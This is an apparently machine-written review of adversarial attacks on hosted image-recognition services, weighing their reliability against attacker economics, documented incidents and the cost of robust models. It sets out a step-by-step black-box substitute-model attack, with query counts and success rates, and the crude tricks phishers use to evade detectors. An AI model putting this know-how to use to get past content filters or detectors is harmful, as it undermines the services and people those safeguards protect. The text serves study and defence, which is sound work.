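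This supports the reliability view but requires revising the claim that the model generalises poorly, since its fragile patterns work on new photographs from the same source. The model gets correct answers by relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, and no amount of testing on ordinary photographs will expose that. Removing these patterns usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so a provider that optimises only for ordinary accuracy has a reason to keep them.

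Fragile features are probably not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features, and that a new network trained on those examples learns nothing general. Their work also does not show that fragile features explain errors caused by noise or fog. In August 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* reported that nobody had yet explicitly modelled such features to explain how networks cope with corrupted images.

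### Random noise against a hosted service

The experiments described so far used models whose weights the researchers held. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a hosted model through its public demonstration page. They used impulse noise, which makes randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. For each of 100 photographs, they started with 5 percent noise and added 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels.

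Making the service mislabel a photograph took 14.25 percent noise on average, and 35 percent was enough for every photograph. The service labelled an airplane "bird" and a teapot "biology". Hiding faces from it took more noise, 23.8 percent on average over 40 portraits. People could still recognise what the pictures showed.

The method needed no gradient or substitute model, and it used the service's answers only to decide when to stop. The result fits the reliability view well because a cheap camera sensor can produce similar speckles by accident. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020), a study of what developers need to know about vision services, cites the result as an example of unreliability that can "leak" into the applications customers build.

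But this noise was heavy. On an image with 150,528 values, 14.25 percent impulse noise alters about 21,000 of them and has a Euclidean norm of roughly 73 or more, at least 27 times that of a gradient-sign perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.007$. The experiment shows that the service was fragile under heavy noise, but it provides little evidence of how the service would respond to a small, computed perturbation. The researchers kept adding noise to each picture until the service failed, so 14.25 percent is the average noise level at which it failed, not its error rate.

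Google's Vision API has changed since April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that it had become more robust to perturbation, but that rotating a picture could still change its labels. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), Goodman and Wei misled four providers' services with noise, rotation and colour changes.

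### Whether the two improve together in large models

If adversarial attacks and accidental errors have the same cause, a model that resists one should resist the other. In 2019, Ford and colleagues found this partly true of small networks. Adversarial training improved average performance on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and noise, but reduced performance on fog and low contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network labelled 55.3 percent of images correctly, compared with 85.7 percent for the ordinary one. They also noted that adversarial training had made one network for handwritten digits more resistant to small perturbations without improving its performance in noise.

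Experiments on much larger models have since produced a similar pattern. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared versions of LLaVA, an openly available model that answers questions about images. Each version had a different image encoder, the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. One used the standard encoder, CLIP. Others used FARE and Sim-CLIP, which are copies of CLIP later given adversarial training, or the Robust-LLaVA encoder, which went through adversarial training on a far larger scale. The attacks tried to make the models produce one of three chosen captions for 25 photographs, using changes with a max norm of 8/255 (about 0.03). For corruptions, the researchers measured how far the caption score fell between the mildest and the most severe level.

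| Image encoder | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Drop under Gaussian noise | Drop under fog | Drop under contrast loss | Mean drop over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100% | 34% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| FARE | 12% | 56% | 84% | 94% | 52% |
| Sim-CLIP | 3% | 49% | 82% | 96% | 49% |
| Robust-LLaVA | 0% | 28% | 57% | 96% | 34% |

Standard CLIP failed against every attack but handled corruptions best overall. The Robust-LLaVA encoder stopped every attack and did slightly better than CLIP in noise, but much worse in fog and low contrast. This may be because fog and low contrast weaken the strong visible differences that a hardened encoder relies on, though the comparison did not test this. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so hardening may not explain the whole gap.

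Other work supports this conclusion. *REVAL* (2025) found that large vision-language models performed well on corrupted images but lost accuracy when attacked with images computed on a different model. One model's accuracy dropped by 41.1 percent. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reported that a version of CLIP hardened against attacks was less robust than the standard version to natural variation in its inputs. In a more controlled test on small images, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gradually narrowed a layer inside a network. As the layer narrowed, accuracy fell on ordinary images and also on corrupted ones, from 77.2 to 50.2 percent for the corrupted images, but resistance to attack was low at every width.

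Larger scale does seem to reduce the conflict between ordinary performance and resistance to attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared two versions of LLaVA, one using standard CLIP and the other using an encoder trained adversarially on image and text data from the web. Their caption scores on ordinary photographs were almost the same, at 121.3 with standard CLIP and 122.7 with the adversarially trained encoder. Under the strongest attack, the scores were 1.6 and 57.2, a difference that a test on ordinary photographs would have missed.

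The evidence supports the view that some of the errors share a cause, especially errors on noisy inputs. It does not support the idea that making a model more reliable will make it secure, or the reverse. All of these comparisons used models that researchers could download, so they show what can happen in a hosted model but not how any particular provider's model behaves.

### What changes when someone looks for the errors

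Suppose that 1 percent of candidate inputs make a hosted model fail, and that each fails independently of the others. Three hundred honest users who each send one picture will see about three errors between them, and each user's own risk stays at 1 percent. An attacker who tries 300 candidates will find at least one failure with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The attacker can discard the 299 candidates that were no use to him and keep submitting the successful one for as long as the model stays the same. The service then fails on close to 100 percent of his inputs, while its measured error rate is still 1 percent.

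The independence assumption can overstate the danger, because variations of one picture all start at the same distance from the boundary and so tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all pictures have a 2 percent failure rate per try and the other half never fail. The average is still 1 percent, but an attacker who needs to get one particular picture through has only about a 50 percent chance after 300 tries. If any picture of a certain kind will do, the attacker can switch to another. The assumption can also understate the danger, since an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next candidate does better than one who guesses blindly.

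Accidental errors are not always independent either. A faulty scanner can spoil a whole day's invoices, but it does so regardless of how much an error on each one would cost.

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | Users and their equipment, with no interest in causing an error | A person who wants a wrong output |
| Are errors independent? | Often roughly, except when many inputs share a fault | No; attempts build on earlier ones, and a success can be reused |
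| Does average accuracy inform? | Yes, if the test inputs resemble the customer's | Very little |
| Does the threat adapt to a fix? | No | Yes, if the attacker still has a reason to try |
| Which test suits it? | Random corruptions at several levels of severity | A search for the worst perturbation, designed with the defence in mind |

The two settings differ most in what a fix achieves. When Hosseini and colleagues passed their noisy pictures through a standard noise filter, Google's service returned mostly the original labels. That may permanently solve the problem for a customer with poor cameras, because the type of noise won't change in response to the filter. But an attacker can rotate the picture instead, or compute a perturbation that survives the filter.

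The cost of an error can also depend on whether an attacker caused it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of a model that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it out of reach. Two errors that count equally towards an accuracy figure can therefore differ in cost by orders of magnitude.

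Testing for accidental failures is easier than testing for attacks. If a tester tries 300 random corruptions and sees no failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, grades many of its corruptions as low, medium or high severity, so a customer can pick the conditions its own users are likely to encounter.

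A search for the worst perturbation gives no comparable assurance. Any adversarial example it finds proves a weakness, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. Ford and colleagues suggest using random noise as an easy first check on any claimed defence. Several published defences had appeared to work because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, and none of those they tested made the model more robust to noise. A defence that fails this check is suspect, but one that passes still needs testing against someone trying to break it.

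## The case that the risk is small for most services

People who think the risk is small accept that hosted models can be fooled, but argue that computing a perturbation is rarely an attacker's easiest option. Someone who wants to get a banned picture onto a website, for example, can crop it, write over part of it, or try posting it from a new account. They conclude that most companies should spend their security budgets on something else. Their argument depends on what attackers want, how much effort each option takes, and what attackers have done so far.

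### What an attacker is free to change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared the rules researchers set for attackers with the situations real attackers face. Under the usual rules, the attacker receives a random image from the test data, may add a perturbation of norm at most $\varepsilon$, and wins if the model then mislabels the image. They reported that well over fifty papers on defences used these rules, and looked for a real product or service that the rules would describe. They sorted the candidates by what the attacker has to preserve.

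| What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware, or an objectionable picture of any kind |
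| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirated boxing match shows why the top row is empty. Viewers want the stream to get through, and they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already crop and add borders, and some film a television screen. A spammer has even more freedom because he has no original to stay close to and can design his image from scratch.

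Even when an attacker wants to be subtle, a norm is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it changes most pixel values and so counts as a large perturbation.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether an attacker would choose a perturbation at all. Researchers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign altered to make self-driving cars crash. Altering a sign subtly takes effort and expertise and may not fool the car's model, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since wind blows them down. Similarly, someone who wants to pass as an employee at a guarded entrance would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses, because the glasses fool only the camera and the mask also fools the guard.

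They conceded that subtlety may help the attacker by giving him deniability or delaying discovery. The supplier who doctors a scanned invoice needs it, because the document has to look honest to an auditor. But he can start from any invoice and leave visible specks that pass for a bad scan, so the usual rules don't describe his attack either.

Some of the criticism is out of date. *SoK* (2024), a framework for comparing what attackers know, notes that research has moved on to inputs that merely look genuine or carry a payload. The argument also shows only that small perturbations are a small part of what attackers can do to a filter. A test with small perturbations would understate the filter's total exposure, because attackers have more freedom than the test allows.

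### Three working systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) added evidence from practice. The team included researchers at Meta and at the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. Their main point is that a model is one component of a larger system, and an attacker has to get past the whole system.

Their first case is spam on Facebook. Someone who wants to post a pornographic image with a link faces four layers of defence. One looks for automated behaviour, which stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time. Another checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and a third checks whether its activity resembles a spammer's. The last layer, which most research attacks target, uses models that classify the content, such as nudity detectors.

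Spammers whom Facebook blocks usually can't tell which layer of its defenses detected them. Facebook may ban them, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post on different occasions. This makes it hard for spammers to use these responses to refine a perturbation.

This is good evidence about Facebook but weaker about the customers of hosted services. A small website that publishes whatever a moderation service approves may have only one layer of defense, the one Facebook applies last.

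For the second case, a security company let the team examine a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare pages and find login forms. In July 2022 it marked as uncertain 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of the screenshots to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

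The 100 pages relied on crude tricks. The attackers restyled the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left out the name on 16. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so many pages combined more than one. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradient computations to make the pages, but said they could not be certain.

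A blurred logo can still be an adversarial example, because the attacker altered the page on purpose, the detector had trouble recognizing it, and a hurried person may still take it for the bank's site. The study supports the title's claim about gradients, but it also documents criminals evading a commercial image-recognition system with some success.

The third case was a 2021 contest. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the pages' code so that each page looked the same but seven detectors all gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could submit any page and see the probabilities, much as an account holder can with a hosted model that returns scores. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

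An attack that uses fewer queries can take more human work, although research papers often measure an attack's effort by its number of queries. The winning attack used the fewest queries, but the two winners, scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last of 42 days, while one person working alone had completed the third-placed entry by day 12. That is up to 84 person-days against 12, though the gap in actual work was probably smaller because the winners had waited to see how others did. The fourth team used many queries, but these were automated and likely took little human effort.

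The winners first planned to copy the detectors with a substitute model, but gave this up because it needs many queries and the leader at the time had used only a few hundred. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The contest therefore supports the claim that expertise can replace gradient computations, but it offers detector owners little reassurance because all seven detectors failed.

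### Costs that the research leaves out

Apruzzese and colleagues then checked how well academic work matched these conditions. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against such attacks, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent covered only deep learning and 63 percent used images. Malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious motive, was the subject of 5 percent. Experiments on real systems were included in 20 percent.

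More than a quarter of the 88 papers did not mention economics. In a 2023 talk about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three gave a cost in money, and that none of the measurements counted human labour. These figures describe the research literature rather than the danger, because an attack can work even if the paper presenting it leaves out the cost of labour.

Konstantin Berlin, who headed AI at the security company Sophos, discussed attackers' expenses in a text that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing the perturbation. He also asked why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

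Raff and colleagues describe other attacks that are easier than using adversarial examples. Malware authors can hide a program's contents from antivirus software with ready-made "packing" tools. An intruder who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Most criminals who target hospitals use ransomware, which pays them directly.

A recent version of the argument appears in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns models that watch network traffic for intrusions. It argues that real attackers can't obtain such a model's gradients, that outsiders are not supposed to query the system, and that the measured features of network traffic depend on each other, so nobody can change one freely. These reasons are persuasive for intrusion detection but apply poorly to a hosted image service, where the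 provider sells answers to anyone with an account and the attacker can set each pixel value freely. In both settings, though, attackers have simpler methods available.

### Who can reach the model

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what access outsiders have to their systems. Of the respondents, 32.8 percent said a third party could both query the model and see its outputs. Another 25.1 percent said outsiders had no access to data, model, queries or outputs, and 7.4 percent said outsiders could submit queries but not see the outputs.

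Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with what attacks require. Only 4.1 percent of respondents gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, but 34.6 percent gave enough for a black-box attack. The researchers also compared the number of queries respondents allow with the number published black-box attacks need.

| Queries open to a third party | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
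|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. More than half of the companies in their sample allowed fewer than 100 queries or none, and most of the published attacks they compared need more. But companies that allow more than a few queries often set no limit. An attacker could make 100 queries at 28.9 percent of the companies and 1,000 at 24.1 percent, so raising the number of queries an attack needs from 100 to 1,000 would protect few additional companies.

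The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, through social media and professional networks. Respondents described access to their systems, so the 34.6 percent are systems that an attacker could try to fool, and some attempts would fail. The survey did not separate companies that train their own models from customers of a hosted service. A customer can truthfully answer that outsiders may not query its system, but if it uses a ready-made model, anyone can open an account with the provider and practise attacks on the same model. For those customers, the survey probably understates exposure.

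### When a robust model pays for itself

A provider could respond to this exposure by training a robust model, one that resists adversarial examples, but such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out when that trade is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $c_n$ and $c_a$ the costs of an ordinary error and an adversarial one. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per input is then

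$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p$$

Against the robust model, attacks gain nothing. It still gets some attack inputs wrong, but only at its usual error rate, $1-A+z$:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Setting the two costs equal and cancelling what they share gives $c_a p(A-z) = c_n(1-p)z$. The left side is what robustness saves on attacks and the right side is what it costs everyone else. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that is still worth accepting:

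$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack. If errors on attacks and errors on ordinary inputs do equal harm, a robust model is worth using only if it gives up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Because robust models usually lose accuracy and cost more to train, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

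The result depends heavily on the inputs, however. This table gives the break-even loss in percentage points for $A = 0.95$.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Both errors cost the same | Adversarial error costs 100 times as much | Adversarial error costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 48 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 8.6 |

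If one input in a hundred is an attack and adversarial errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, a company should accept almost any robust model on offer. If attacks are a thousand times rarer and the costs are the same, it should reject almost all of them. A site that sorts holiday photographs probably belongs near the bottom left of the table. A bank screening loan applications may belong well to the right, because fraud can cost it far more than an honest borrower's default.

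Training is a further cost. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes from 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. Spread this premium over all the model's predictions and call the amount per prediction $D$. If both kinds of error cost the same amount $c$, the robust model pays only when

$$c\,(pA - z) > D$$

Suppose the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, so that $pA - z$ is 0.0045. With a premium of one cent per prediction, the model is worth using only if an error costs more than 2.22 dollars. If the model loses 0.95 percentage points or more, $pA - z$ is zero or negative, and the model is not worth using however much an error costs.

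A provider that hosts one model for many customers can spread the extra cost of robust training over billions of predictions, so $D$ may be tiny. But every customer gets the same loss of accuracy $z$, including those whom nobody attacks. A single robust model for everyone could therefore do more harm than good on average and still be what the few customers at serious risk need.

Some of the model's assumptions favour robustness. Real attacks on ordinary models often fail, especially when the attacker has to guess at the model's details, and some attacks on robust models succeed. Let the success rates be $s$ against the ordinary model and $r$ against the robust one. The break-even loss is then

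$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,(s-r)}{c_n(1-p)}$$

For example, if $s = 0.3$, $r = 0.1$, one input in a hundred is an attack, and the cost ratio is 100, the acceptable loss falls from 48 percentage points to about 20.

Other assumptions favour the ordinary model. The argument assumes that the share of attacks $p$ stays fixed, but attackers who discover that a model is easy to fool are likely to send more. It also assumes that $z$ is substantial. It usually was when researchers worked with small networks, but Malik and colleagues found almost no difference on ordinary photographs between a standard image encoder and one given large-scale adversarial training. If that holds for other tasks, the main objection becomes the cost of training, which is the cost a large provider can most easily bear.

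Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion "Impractical", because an attacker who already has the model and its training data probably has easier ways to do damage. But they rate black-box evasion "Realistic", because the attacker needs only ordinary access to the service. This rating means that an attacker can expect a reasonable chance of success and that a robust model would be an important defence. They chose both ratings by judgement, without data on how often attacks occur. Despite the "Realistic" rating, they recommend that most companies try other safeguards first, such as restricting who can obtain predictions and auditing a random sample of them.

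### Documented incidents

If real attackers often used computed perturbations, some cases should have become public. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues got two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a more specialised source called ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems and includes case studies. Raff and colleagues started from these case studies, left out those that lacked independent details or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known academic attacks that were claimed to be practical. Of the resulting eight cases, three concern copying a translation model, leaking a face-recognition company's data and code, and copying search results, none of which is evasion.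 The table sorts the other five cases and the phishing pages by who was responsible.

| Case | Method | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Blurred, cropped or missing logos | Malicious use, apparently without gradients |
| Chinese tax-invoice fraud (Raff and colleagues) | Stolen photographs and deepfakes | Malicious use, without perturbations |
| Proofpoint spam filter (Raff and colleagues) | Emails designed on a copy of the filter | Researcher demonstration, disclosed to the company |
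| Cylance antivirus (Raff and colleagues) | Trusted text added to malware | Researcher demonstration, disclosed to the company |
| Speaker verification (Raff and colleagues) | A computed sound played while an impostor speaks | Academic demonstration |
| Patterned sticker on a hat (Raff and colleagues) | A printed pattern that hinders face recognition | Academic demonstration |

The tax fraud caused by far the largest known loss in this group, 77 million US dollars. A Chinese government office used face recognition to confirm who was submitting an invoice. The criminals obtained photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. The system accepted a false identity, so its output lost integrity. But the criminals did not alter an input whose correct label a person would still recognise, and a clerk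 watching the same video might also have believed it.

Researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email product wrote information about its judgement into the messages it processed. They collected enough of it to train a substitute model, worked out which emails that model would let through, and used them against the real filter. This is close to what an attacker would do to a hosted model that returns scores. Raff and colleagues rate the danger as low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's system. That assessment relies on Proofpoint's response to the report, and the company has an interest in describing its product as safe.

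Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a machine-learning detector, along with a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Researchers took the program apart, found text that the list treated as a sign of trusted software, and added it to malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites the firm Skylight Cyber's July 2019 account as evidence that such attacks already work on deep networks. The attack did not require gradients, but it did require studying the program closely. The researchers could do that because Cylance shipped the detector to its customers' computers, which a hosting provider does not do.

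None of the six cases is a confirmed instance of a criminal using a computed perturbation. This fits the view that the risk is small, but six cases that researchers selected for other reasons are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

### Why the missing incidents prove little

A successful evasion leaves behind an ordinary-looking file and a wrong label. For the public to hear of it, somebody has to notice the error, recognise it as an attack, and publish the details. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these happens one time in ten. Only one attack in a thousand then becomes public. A thousand successful attacks would produce one report on average, and there would be about a 37 percent chance of no report at all:

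$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The lack of reports is still some evidence against attacks. At the same reporting rate, there is only about a 5 percent chance that 3,000 attacks would produce no reports. Very large campaigns and thefts on the scale of the tax fraud are also easier to notice. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against widespread, costly attacks than against occasional ones that do modest damage.

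The phishing study avoids part of this problem, since the researchers looked for attacks instead of waiting for reports. It is strong evidence that crude tricks are common but much weaker evidence that subtle ones are rare, because the researchers looked only at pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A good adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits, and a phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless would not have been among the pages examined. The researchers also chose their 100 pages by eye, and a small perturbation is hard to see.

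Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can seldom tell from a suspicious file whether the attacker computed the perturbation or made a lucky guess, and that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. On a poster about the work, they accept that real attackers may compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could settle the question.

Whether an attacker computes gradients may not matter much to the victim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker follows nearly the same procedure as one who computes gradients, but searches less efficiently. A provider could be right that nobody computes gradients against its model, and this attack could still succeed.

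The cheapest attack can also change. Suppose an attacker can choose between methods, and that a method takes a one-off cost $f$ to develop and a further cost $k$ for each input. If he sends $m$ inputs and a share $s$ of them succeed, each success costs him

$$\frac{k + f/m}{s}$$

Suppose that cropping a picture by hand takes $1 of labor, needs no development and works one time in five, so each success costs $5. A tool that computes perturbations costs $1,000 to build and 10 cents per picture to run, and it works four times in five. With the tool, each success costs an attacker about $12.60 if he has 100 pictures and about $1.40 if he has 1,000, so he would crop by hand in the first case and build the tool in the second.

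Better defences, like a larger campaign, can make the tool worthwhile. If the provider trains its filter on cropped pictures and cropping then works only one time in fifty, the cost of cropping rises to 50 dollars per success, and even the small attacker does better with the tool. Attackers also have more reason to use the tool if someone else builds it and gives it away, as happened with the packing tools that malware authors use. Berlin's remark that the expense lies in engineering explains why computed attacks are uncommon now, but one person can do that engineering for many others.

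Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its conventional security and its models' accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option for attackers, so they argue that robustness belongs at least in its long-term plans. They recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on start sooner. A provider of ready-made hosted models is in that last group, even if most of its customers face little risk individually.

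## Whether keeping the model secret protects it

Providers keep their models' weights secret mainly for commercial reasons. An attacker can get around this secrecy by computing a perturbation on a substitute model and sending the perturbed input to the hosted one. The attack works if the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also fools the hosted model. Whether it transfers depends partly on where the substitute comes from.

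### Training a substitute on the hosted model's answers

Papernot and colleagues used the hosted model to label the substitute's training data. Their attacker sees only the label $\ell(x)$ that the hosted model returns for an input $x$, and proceeds as follows:

1. He collects a small set $S_0$ of suitable inputs. For handwritten digits, the researchers took 150 images from the MNIST test set or drew 100 digits themselves on a laptop trackpad.
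2. He picks a network design that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. He sends the images to the hosted model and records its labels.
4. He trains the substitute, $G$, on the labelled images.
5. He makes one new image from each existing one, adds the new images to the set, and returns to step 3.
6. After several rounds, he computes adversarial examples on $G$, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the hosted model.

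Step 5 is the important one. The researchers had tried querying with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise doesn't look like digits. They chose new points with the substitute's Jacobian instead. This is the matrix $J_G(x)$ of derivatives, with one row per class, and each row lists how fast that class's output changes as each pixel value changes. The attacker takes the row for the label that the hosted model gave, keeps only the signs, and moves the image a distance $\lambda$ along them:

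$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_G(x)[\ell(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\,\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\rho$ counts the rounds, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. The new images are shifted in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the hosted model's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. Finding those boundaries matters more to the attacker than how well the substitute reads digits.

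Each round doubles the set. The attacker already has labels for the old half, so the total number of queries after $\rho$ rounds, starting from $n$ images, is

$$n \cdot 2^{\rho}$$

With $n = 100$, this gives 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six, the numbers Papernot and colleagues report for their attacks on Amazon and Google. They also report 6,400 for MetaMind, but that matches only the run that started from 100 hand-drawn digits. The run that started from 150 images would have needed 9,600.

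Ten rounds from 100 images would take 102,400 queries, so the researchers also tried a version that needs fewer. After the first $\sigma$ rounds, the attacker extends only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round, so $\rho$ rounds from $n$ images take $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ queries. With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries and six rounds take 2,000.

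### What the substitutes achieved

MetaMind's service trained a deep network that classified 94.97 percent of test digits correctly. The substitute that started from MNIST images classified only 81.20 percent correctly, and the one that started from the hand-drawn digits only 67.00 percent. Even so, the hosted network misclassified 84.24 percent of the adversarial examples computed on the first substitute and 78.72 percent of those computed on the second.

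For the models hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers compared deep-network substitutes with logistic regression substitutes, which are much simpler and add up weighted pixel values. The table shows the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, deep-network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep-network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
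|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (cheaper version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The headline figures, 96.19 percent for Amazon and 88.94 percent for Google, come from the least demanding attack. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple substitute worked. The researchers never found out what type of model Google used.

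These are high success rates for an attacker who saw only labels, but the conditions favored the attack. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person could still read the digits but would notice the change. Against a network on the researchers' own machine, increasing the perturbation size from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the success rate from 22.35 to 85.22 percent. The rates for the hosted models also include the 5 to 8 percent of digits that those models misread without any perturbation.

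The targets were also small. The researchers had all three models trained for themselves, and each model recognised digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ten classes that the attacker knew. The Google product was Cloud Prediction, which trained a model from a table of data that the researchers uploaded, not Cloud Vision, the ready-made service that recognises objects in photographs.

The number of queries grows quickly as the task becomes more varied. The researchers also tested a locally trained network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign, starting from 500 or 1,000 images. By the doubling rule, six rounds take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. Between 64 and 69 percent of the examples fooled the target at a max norm of 0.3. An attacker who started with ten images for each of a thousand classes would need 640,000 queries for six rounds, unless they used the version that makes fewer queries.

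### Why an adversarial example transfers

It is not obvious that a poor copy of a model should share its weaknesses. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, so a step that crosses the boundary in one often crosses it in another. The linear model from the first section shows how little similarity is enough. There, a perturbation with every sign right moved the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If the attacker's substitute gives the right sign for only a share $a$ of the pixels, the hosted model's score moves by

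$$\varepsilon m n\,(2a - 1)$$

With $a = 1$, this is the full white-box effect, 10.5 in the earlier example. With $a = 0.5$, the substitute is no better than guessing, and the expected effect is zero. A substitute that is right for 55 percent of the pixels still moves the score by 1.05, about 39 times as far as random noise typically does. The attacker could then recover the full white-box effect by making the perturbation ten times as large. That may be why transfer attacks tend to use larger perturbations than white-box attacks do.

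Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement between their substitutes and a target they held themselves. For each pixel, they counted how often the two models' loss gradients were both positive and compared this with the count expected from two unrelated models. The resulting statistic was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for real pairs. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are. This is good evidence that the gradients are correlated, but the statistic is a poor guide to how many adversarial examples will transfer. The transfer rate was 61.17 percent for the substitute with the highest score and 75.74 percent for the one with the lowest.

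Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features, described earlier, are one possible cause of correlated gradients. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five networks of the same design on five separate sets of 10,000 images of digits. At least 49 percent of the examples computed on one network fooled each of the others. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks that share no training images, although all five sets came from the same collection.

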